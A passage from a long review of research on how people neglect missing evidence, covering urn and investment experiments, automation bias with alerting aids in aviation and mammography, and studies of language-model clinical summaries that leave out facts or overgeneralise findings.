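One group knew the exact rule. A second group knew that five balls were drawn each time and that the computer would show only some of them, but not how it chose which ones. A third group was told only that the number of balls on the screen would vary.

The right answer was 60 for about a third of participants. People who knew the rule guessed 60 in 31 percent of rounds, so on average they did not overestimate the red balls. Those who knew only that some balls were missing guessed 60 in 53 percent of rounds, and those who knew nothing about missing balls did so in 57 percent. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so telling people that they were seeing only part of the evidence had no detectable effect.

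It did not make them more cautious either. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence tended to rise as the rounds went on. This is surprising because many participants saw almost only red balls from an urn they knew could be at most 60 percent red. People kept taking the sample at face value even as doing so became less and less reasonable.

López-Pérez and colleagues doubt that these participants were unaware of the problem. They suggest that people may well suspect that a sample is skewed, but if they don't know how, they have no obvious way to correct it and so treat it as representative. This differs from both of the explanations that Enke compared, because the person has thought of the missing evidence and might have the skill to correct for it, but lacks the necessary information.

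Their results fit this account but do not establish it. The argument assumes that people who have been told about missing draws will keep them in mind, but Enke's participants had been told much more and often did not. If the second group had been thinking about the hidden balls but did not know how to allow for them, they should have been less confident than people who knew the rule. They were no less confident, which is easier to explain if most of them had stopped thinking about the hidden balls.

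When people knew the rule, Enke still found substantial neglect, but López-Pérez and colleagues found almost none. The most likely reason, which López-Pérez and colleagues suggest, is that their task was easier. A participant who knew that all red balls appeared only had to count them and divide by the total number of draws. Enke's participants had to average several different numbers and supply values for the missing ones. This explanation fits Enke's finding that simpler sums reduce neglect, but no experiment has yet varied both complexity and knowledge of the rule.

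Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied a form of selection that is harder to see, because it results from other people's decisions. Participants decided whether to invest in projects. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, but an investor saw only one of the dice. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40.

Investors could also consult a growing record of how earlier projects had turned out, sorted by the value of the die they could see. But the record included only projects in which other participants had invested, and those participants had each seen a different die. They tended to invest when their own die was high, so for any given value of the investor's die, the projects on record were better than average.

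Someone who cares only about expected earnings should invest only when the visible die shows 9 or 10. With a 9, the other two dice must add up to at least 13, which has a probability of 36 percent. The expected return is 0.36 × €3.40, or about €1.22, which is more than the cost. With an 8, the probability is 28 percent and the expected return is about €0.95, which is less than the cost. Someone who took the record at face value would invest with a 6 or higher.

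In the last five rounds, participants whose record covered every project were willing to invest at 28 percent of the possible die values. Those whose record left out the rejected projects were willing to invest at 36 percent. Leaving out those projects therefore affected decisions, but the 8-point difference is much smaller than the 30 points expected if participants had ignored the missing projects completely. Participants had also received a full description of how the dice worked, and some probably relied on it. In an extra version without that description, people invested more.

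When a computer player that could see all three dice replaced one of the other investors, the human participants' investment rate rose further, to 42 percent. The computer chose more accurately than the investor it replaced, but because it invested only in successes, it made the record look even better and led people to make worse decisions.

A second experiment, conducted online, separated mistaken beliefs from a taste for risk. Participants made a single investment decision and also chose among lotteries with stated chances of success. One set of lotteries used the true chances and another the inflated chances that the record implied. In the main condition, with about 200 people, investment decisions were on average much closer to the choices made with the inflated chances.

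These experiments manipulated missing evidence, but they do not show whether people forgot the rejected projects or could not correct for them. Working out the odds for three dice is hard, and a participant who suspected that the record was too favourable might have used it anyway because they had nothing better. Barron and colleagues report that people relied on the record less with only two dice, which fits either explanation.

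The same problem could arise on a hospital ward. A doctor might look up how earlier patients with similar laboratory results did after going home, but those records cover only patients whom someone decided to discharge. If some were discharged partly because they had good support at home, the records will make discharge look safer than it is for a patient who lives alone.

### When using only the visible evidence makes sense

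All of these experiments put people in situations where the visible evidence was a poor guide, so they cannot show how often relying on it goes wrong in ordinary life. Some psychologists think this habit is mostly sound. Klaus Fiedler, Peter Juslin and others describe people as "naive intuitive statisticians". In Enke's summary of this account, people are reasonably good at describing the information they have, but wrongly assume that it is an unbiased sample and that its properties carry over directly to everything they have not seen.

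López-Pérez and colleagues found some support for this. About 60 percent of the guesses by participants who did not know the rule were what correct reasoning would give if the visible balls were a complete and fair sample. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking followed this pattern more closely, which made them more likely to overestimate. Courses in statistics made no consistent difference. The participants' errors came mostly from misunderstanding where their sample came from, rather than from faulty reasoning about it.

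The assumption does no harm when evidence is missing for reasons unrelated to the question. If a screen has room for only three of a patient's ten results, and those three are chosen at random, their average is an unbiased estimate of the average of all ten.

Selected evidence can be harmless. Barron and colleagues ran a version in which all investors saw the same die. Rejected projects were still missing from the record, but investors had rejected them because of a number the participant could also see. So among projects where that die showed a 9, those on record were no better than those left out. Participants invested at about the same rate as participants who had a complete record. In the hospital example, a record of discharged patients would be a fair guide if the earlier doctors had looked only at the laboratory results that the present doctor is using to find similar cases.

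Even a random sample is not always enough. In Enke's version with random draws, participants knew that the hidden draws had an expected value of 100, but they ignored this and relied on the visible average. That average would have been a sensible estimate for someone who knew nothing about the hidden draws. A doctor makes the same mistake if she knows how similar patients usually fare but judges a patient's risk only from what is on the screen.

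A small random sample also usually understates how much values vary. Four random draws from Enke's six values will include both a 50 and a 150 less than a quarter of the time. Someone who assumes that all possible draws vary only as much as the visible ones will usually underestimate how common extreme values are, and so be too confident.

A broader objection is that the choice of experiment determines how irrational people look. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, point out that psychologists changed their minds about human judgment remarkably fast. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians, but by 1974 Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky were arguing that people rely on shortcuts that can lead to serious errors.

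Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute much of this reversal to a change in method. The earlier experiments typically let people learn from a long series of observations, while the later ones mostly described a situation in words and asked for a judgment. In the 604 experiments they analyzed, descriptions dominated after 1974. The analysis covers updating beliefs on new evidence, judging the probability of combined events, framing, and anchoring, which is the pull of an initial number on later estimates. It does not cover the neglect of missing evidence, so it is only indirectly relevant here.

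The objection has some force against the question about Steve the librarian and against the fault trees, where people judged from a description and had no chance to learn. It is weaker against the experiments on selection. López-Pérez and colleagues gave people ten rounds of observations, and the overestimates grew. Barron and colleagues gave them twenty rounds and records of up to 2,000 projects, and they still invested too much. Enke's participants did not improve after feedback on six tasks, although the older research used much longer series.

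Experience may help less with missing evidence than with other judgments because it can leave out the same evidence. The investors never saw how the rejected projects would have turned out, so more rounds only added to a skewed record. Similarly, a doctor who hears about discharged patients only when they return to her hospital could practise for years without learning about those who went elsewhere.

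## Silent alarms and abandoned checks

In the experiments on selection, participants had to allow for evidence they could not see. Doctors and pilots who use an alerting system face a similar problem whenever no alert appears, because they have to judge whether that means nothing is wrong.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a hospital has software that warns doctors about dangerously low sodium, a problem that affects one patient in 100. The software signals 90 percent of the patients who have the problem (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 percent of those who do not (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, 100 have low sodium, and the software misses 10 of them. It also stays silent for 9,405 of the 9,900 patients without the problem. For a patient with no alert,

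risk of low sodium = 10 ÷ (10 + 9,405) = 0.0011, or about 0.11%

When no alert appears, the risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent, so the doctor has good reason to worry less.

Now suppose the software monitors potassium but not sodium. It is as likely to stay silent for a patient with low sodium as for any other patient, so the risk is still 1 percent. The doctor's screen looks the same as before. If she assumes the software has checked the sodium, she underestimates the risk by a factor of about nine.

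A doctor who does not know whether the software covers sodium should settle on a figure in between, about 0.57 percent if she thinks the chances are even. To reach it, she has to consider what the software looks for and how often it misses it, neither of which is on the screen. WYSIATI would lead her to leave those facts out. She might wrongly infer that low sodium would have set off an alert, or she might not think about sodium at all because nothing on the screen reminds her of it.

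An aid may miss some forms of the problem it looks for. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) considers an AI that would rule out some screening mammograms without a human reading. Of the 85,220 examinations that the AI ruled out, 223 (0.26 percent) were of patients with cancer, so its silence was fairly reassuring. But radiologists working in the usual way had recalled 141 of those 223 patients for further tests, and anyone who took the AI's silence as final would have missed those cancers. The AI also picked out 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed.

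An aid's silence adds less information when the aid misses the same cases as its user. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) examined patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. In 18 of them, cancer was found after a negative screening examination. The AI gave 8 of those examinations a low risk score, and in another 7 it marked the wrong part of the breast. Because the sample contains only cancers that screening had missed, it cannot show how often the AI fails in general, but it suggests that a second all-clear may be worth little for cancers that are hard to see.

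### Events that the aid did not announce

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and four gauges, and had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. If a student didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

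The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, while students without it missed 0.18. The events were evidently easy to notice for someone watching for them.

Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who did not. The aid was wrong or silent on 12 events, so a student who only followed it would have scored 88. Relying heavily on the aid was therefore better than working without it, but not as good as also watching the gauges.

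The experiment supports WYSIATI only indirectly. The researchers varied whether students had an aid, not what information was missing, and the gauges were in plain view throughout. Many students with an aid to announce events seem to have stopped looking for events themselves. They may have forgotten about the gauges, or decided to leave them to the aid.

### Cancers without a prompt

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reported a similar pattern among medical professionals using a tool that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. An earlier trial with 50 readers had found that the marks made no difference to accuracy on average. But that trial included few cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a set of 60 cases, half of them cancers, with many more of these misses.

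Twenty readers saw the cases with the tool's marks. Their results were so poor that the researchers then gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. The percentages below are the share of decisions in which readers correctly recalled the patient for further tests.

| Cancers in the set | With the tool's marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
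| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers may have been invisible on a mammogram. When the researchers excluded them, readers recalled 33 percent of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54 percent without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the tool recalled fewer cancers of every kind, including those the tool had marked correctly, and slightly fewer healthy patients. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because these readers were generally less inclined to recall anyone. That would not easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones.

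The readers also had some reason to find the absence of a mark reassuring. All of those who saw the marks had used the tool in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy patients. At most a quarter of the unmarked cases in any set were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases, or a third, were cancers, and the researchers deliberately did not tell readers that the tool would now miss more cancers.

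The tool was missing most of the cancers, but some readers did not notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the missing marks could have misled readers. Some may have stopped searching early, never seen the cancer, and so lacked the evidence. Others may have seen something ambiguous and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. These readers would have had the evidence but given too much weight to the missing mark.

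Recording where readers look could help separate these errors, but few studies have measured how such tools change a radiologist's search, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026). The timing of the marks seems to matter. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) cites earlier work in which people relied too heavily on marks, especially when the marks appeared at the start rather than after a first decision.

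The tool that Alberdi and colleagues studied is more than twenty years old, and studies of newer systems have more mixed results. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues had either an AI or a radiologist read the mammograms of 220 women first. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with the first reader's marks visible. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader left 32 of those misses uncorrected.

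That figure combines misses by the AI and by radiologists. It also lacks a comparison with second readers who had not seen the first reader's marks, so the remaining cancers may just have been hard to see. The study provides some evidence that second readers did not defer more to the AI than to radiologists. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the error came from the AI. Most of that difference came from false alarms that the second readers rejected, so it is weaker evidence of how they responded when the first reader raised no alarm.

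Radiologists can overrule an aid that finds nothing. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) tested an AI on X-rays of children with a brittle-bone condition. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. The count leaves out cases in which most radiologists wrongly agreed with the AI, so it cannot show how often they missed a fracture because the AI had not flagged it.

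### Following wrong advice

The aid in the flight task also gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the map or the gauges. The students obeyed 3.92 of them on average, and 23 percent obeyed all six.

Skitka wanted to know whether people who make this mistake don't check the other instruments, or check them and still believe the computer. She asked 70 other students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane. The flight computer showed a fire in engine 1, the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to shut one down. They made this choice 18 times, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

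Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concluded that people obey wrong instructions mainly because they do not check. This fits WYSIATI, since students gave the gauges proper weight when the readings were in front of them. But the scenarios also differed from the flight task in that the students had no joystick to manage and knew exactly how reliable each source was.

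Students in the car and nuclear scenarios also tended to prefer action. They usually followed whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated that they should stop the car or shut down the reactor. In the flight task, the wrong instructions were to press a button when the gauges usually gave no reason to do anything. Some students may have obeyed because acting felt safer than doing nothing.

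*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment that recorded what people checked. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid suggested a diagnosis to 42 of them. They could check it against the system's readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it. The researchers had trained them for hours and warned them to verify every diagnosis.

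After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Only one of the 14 students who worked without an aid got the same fault wrong. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but the other 11 had opened them all.

Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

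They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation right after the aid's error to ask what each student had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary readings. Of the five who had looked at everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the flow had been far below normal. The fifth knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four remembered the readings correctly.

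Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

The students who skipped readings could have seen the missing evidence with one click. They knew the readings existed, so WYSIATI is only one possible reason they skipped them. The students who opened every reading had all the evidence in view. Their error fits Kahneman's broader account of how people settle on one interpretation, but not a narrow definition of WYSIATI that covers only absent evidence. They took their interpretation from the aid's diagnosis and did not take into account a number that contradicted it.

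Across both experiments, 13 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped checks and 16 had not. These numbers are too small to show which mistake is more common. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not verified it properly. Still, a record that someone opened the right file is weak evidence that she used it.

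The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail made students more careful. Half of the students had seen the aid make a mistake at the start. Only 2 of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen the early mistake slowly regained some trust in it but still checked 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others.

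### Wrong ratings on an image in plain view

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known medical experiment on wrong advice, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

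Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones.

These gaps are large, but they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they include any benefit from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would want from a real product. The radiologists could see the whole mammogram, so the experiment did not test how people respond to missing evidence. A radiologist could have followed a wrong rating because it changed how the image looked to her or because she thought the AI was better at the task.

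*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) comes closer to measuring the harm because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without an AI's marks. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only a few readers, so the study is weak evidence about experience in general, but it does show that a mark can make inexperienced readers suspicious of a scan they would otherwise have passed.

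People often follow wrong advice, but not blindly. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants used an aid to choose between manoeuvres. They accepted 75.3 percent of its recommendations when it was right and 56.6 percent when it was wrong, so they must have used other information to tell good recommendations from bad ones. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), an air traffic control simulation with 204 students, addresses a different question, how well people take back control from automation.

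### Effort, responsibility and justified trust

Most of these experiments record only that a person missed a problem or followed bad advice, so they cannot show whether she forgot the other evidence or had a reason not to look at it.

She may have wanted to save effort. If so, we would expect her to check more when checking becomes quicker or mistakes become more serious, and to be able to say what she left unchecked. Someone who had not thought of the missing evidence could name it only after a reminder, like those given in later experiments on prompts and displays.

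There is good evidence that people check less when checking takes more effort. Students in the first life-support experiment checked 97.6 percent of what they needed when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, but 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system to test it. They economised sensibly, gradually dropping readings that were useful but not necessary. But a harder check can also use up attention and make a person forget what is missing, as Enke's more complex sums seem to have done. A decline in checking as difficulty rises therefore does not rule out WYSIATI.

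The flight task gives less support to this explanation. Students with the aid did not track the moving target any better than the others, and they reported trying just as hard, so any effort they saved on the gauges did not show up in either measure.

Alternatively, people may regard checking as the aid's job. If so, they would check more if they were held accountable for the result, even with the same screen and reminders. Accountability would have less effect on people who had no idea that anything was missing.

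In the flight task, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered these questions after the task, and may have been explaining to themselves why they had not watched the gauges. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots more accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

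Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person would help. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Each member may have left the checking to the other, or both may have overlooked the same thing. The result does not favour either explanation.

The strongest alternative to the WYSIATI explanation is that people trust the aid because it is usually right. A radiologist who knows that a tool finds nine cancers in ten has good reason to be reassured when it marks nothing. She will still miss some cancers by trusting it, and an experiment that includes an unusual number of the tool's failures will make her reasonable trust look like a bias. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge this, and the readers in their study had formed their expectations on a version of the test in which the tool missed fewer cancers.

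If justified trust is the explanation, people should rely on an aid more for problems they know it detects well and less for those they know it detects badly. The students in Skitka's scenarios did roughly this when they had exact reliability figures. In the flight task, participants who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors.

General trust in the aid might explain why the flight students did not check the gauges, but it does not justify obeying an instruction that they could see was wrong. They knew that the gauges were never wrong, and they estimated that the aid was correct only about 82 percent of the time, below its true rate of 94 percent. Anyone who noticed a conflict should therefore have followed the gauges.

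A better test would show two groups of doctors the same patient and the same screen with no alert, but tell one group that the software monitors sodium and the other that it does not. Both groups would know that one patient in 100 has low sodium and how accurate the software is for the problems it covers. The first group should put the risk of low sodium at about 0.11 percent and the second at 1 percent.

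If both groups give similarly low figures, and reminding the second group what the software covers corrects its figure, that would be good evidence for WYSIATI. If the second group gives the right figure but still does not order a blood test, its members have thought of the missing evidence, and effort or responsibility more likely explains why they did not order the test. Doctors whose estimates and orders both match what the software covers are justified in their trust. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

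## Written answers and summaries that leave things out

When an alerting system finds nothing, the doctor gets no message, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, nearly always gives her something to read. If she asks it to summarise a patient's record, it produces fluent text under the usual headings, whether or not it has left out something important.

Suppose the doctor deciding about the discharge reads such a summary. It covers the laboratory results, the medicines and the follow-up plan, but leaves out the nurse's note that the patient lives alone. Every sentence is true, and nothing on the page suggests a gap. The sentences also fit together, which according to Kahneman makes people confident.

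### Why omissions are hard to find

If the summary contained a false statement, such as that the patient lives with her daughter, the doctor could look for the daughter in the record, but an omission gives the doctor nothing to look for. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone checking for omissions has to read the record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. The 5,000 hospital stays in its data came with 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about 580 per stay, and a doctor who reads all the notes for a stay saves no time by using the summary.

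Software has similar trouble. Developers often use one language model to check another's output. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on clinical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact note and one that either lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an addition or alteration. Eight versions of a checker, all using the same GPT-family model, scored the notes against the transcript.

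The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would have given 50 percent.

The researchers think that asking "is anything missing?" gives a checker nothing specific to examine. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Two methods worked this way, but the more sensitive one still flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2 percent of intact notes. The lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, but Composo's own checker also did little better than guessing on omissions.

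Answers to questions may also be one-sided because of how models explain them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever explanation makes that answer look most likely. They did not test this idea. If it is right, readers of the explanation see only one side of the case, without being told there is another.

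### How much clinical summaries leave out

The largest manual count comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors helped check the notes, with two assigned to each one.

The doctors counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note did not include it. They classed either error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

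One study of AI-generated consultation notes found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 percent) and omissions of 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). These percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of the notes and the second a share of the transcripts. The second also understates the share of relevant material that was left out, because the transcripts include many sentences that no note needs to record.

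Asgari and colleagues stress that 44 percent of the hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. An individual hallucination was therefore more dangerous. But there were so many more omissions that most of the major errors were omissions:

major omissions per note = 286 ÷ 450 = 0.64

major hallucinations per note = 84 ÷ 450 = 0.19

The first figure counts sentences, and two omitted sentences may contain the same fact, so a typical note probably left out somewhat fewer important facts than that.

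The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. One rewrite of the prompt reduced major omissions in a set of 25 notes from 24 to 10. Repeated changes to another prompt reduced them from 61 to none. But when the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, it made 47 major omissions, although a similar list had helped the checkers that Fox and colleagues tested. So no single omission rate describes GPT-4 or language models in general. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI and started from prompts in their own product, so they have an interest in showing that better prompts solve the problem.

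Some of the instructions could make omissions harder to notice. One prompt limited the note to sections for which the transcript contained information. This keeps the note short, but a reader who finds no family history section cannot tell whether the doctor never asked about it or the model left out the answer.

Other studies find that summaries often leave things out, though their results differ on how omissions compare with false statements. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, studied 100 emergency visits. According to Lin and colleagues, 47 percent of the GPT-4 summaries in that study had omissions and 42 percent had hallucinations. On average, individual errors had low potential for harm.

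In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians used a tool based on the original 2023 version of GPT-4 and commented on 147 of its summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. One physician noticed that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it.

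Kahl and colleagues say that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. If so, 46 may be an undercount, because the physicians reported only what they noticed. But the physicians' comments show that doctors can spot omissions when they have the source notes and know they are evaluating a tool.

These studies used models from 2023, but newer models also leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then used their own tool to detect possible omissions. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of these per summary and confirmed an average of 5.6, counting any that at least one of them accepted. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians reviewed only the tool's top suggestions. It could also be lower, because they saw each missing sentence with a short explanation of its context, which may have made it seem more important than it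 was.

Fox and colleagues also report an audit of three commercial products that write notes from consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3 percent had at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures involved allergies and medicines, which the notes either left out or recorded wrongly.

People leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain an average of one error and four omissions. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated physicians' notes only slightly higher for completeness than a language model's, at 4.16 versus 4.00 out of 5.

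A summary also has to leave out most of its source, so an omission is an error only if the missing fact matters to the reader. Kahl and colleagues point out that emergency and primary care physicians need different facts, but their tool used the same prompt for both. A summary that omits the patient's living arrangements might be fine for a doctor choosing an antibiotic but dangerous for one planning a discharge.

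Researchers know much less about the harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Research summaries without their qualifications

A summary can mention a finding but drop the conditions attached to it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide were better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people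 with the disease. It left out the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee recorded whether summaries broadened a conclusion, rather than count missing facts. A summary could do this by dropping a limit on whom the conclusion applied to, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. Some of their prompts simply asked for a summary, some told the model to work step by step, and some told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows, for 100 medical abstracts, how many summaries made a broad claim that was not in the abstract. Twenty of the abstracts already made a broad claim, so the highest possible number is 80.

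| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Telling the model to be accurate made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone worried about accuracy is likely to add that instruction, and may then trust the summary more.

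The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But the experts were writing for other doctors, and a press office's summaries might have contained more broad claims.

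The measure is strict enough to count a change of tense. In one example, a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind became a claim that it "does not" increase them, which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also checked only whether the broader claims went beyond the original, not whether they were true. Even so, a summary that drops the length of a trial or the group it studied leaves out what readers need to judge how far the result applies.

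### What readers make of the answers

The counts above don't measure how a summary affects its reader. Steyvers and colleagues came closer by measuring how much people believed a model's answers. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The first set of experiments had 122 participants. Some judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others judged short answers that a small version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions.

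The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they obtained from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users do not normally see these numbers. To measure how well confidence matched accuracy, the researchers grouped answers by confidence level and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

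If people are 90 percent confident in a group of answers but only 60 percent of the answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points.

The calibration error was much larger for people than for the models. On the multiple-choice questions, people's error arose mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than everyone else. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error was about 0.29 for both groups.

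People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one answer was right and the other wrong, a model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The overestimate was this large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect too much of it on these questions, as the mammogram readers did when the tool began to miss more cancers. The choice of questions does not explain why people could barely tell which answers were wrong.

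In a second set of experiments, with 179 participants, the researchers began answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and followed this with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after none. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did slightly worse with a long explanation than with none, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The result recalls Oskamp's 1965 study, in which extra information made people more confident but hardly more accurate. (Whether showing the system's reasoning can make people more careful is a separate question.)

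People were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". The researchers therefore looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So part of the problem was that the ordinary explanations left out how uncertain the model was.

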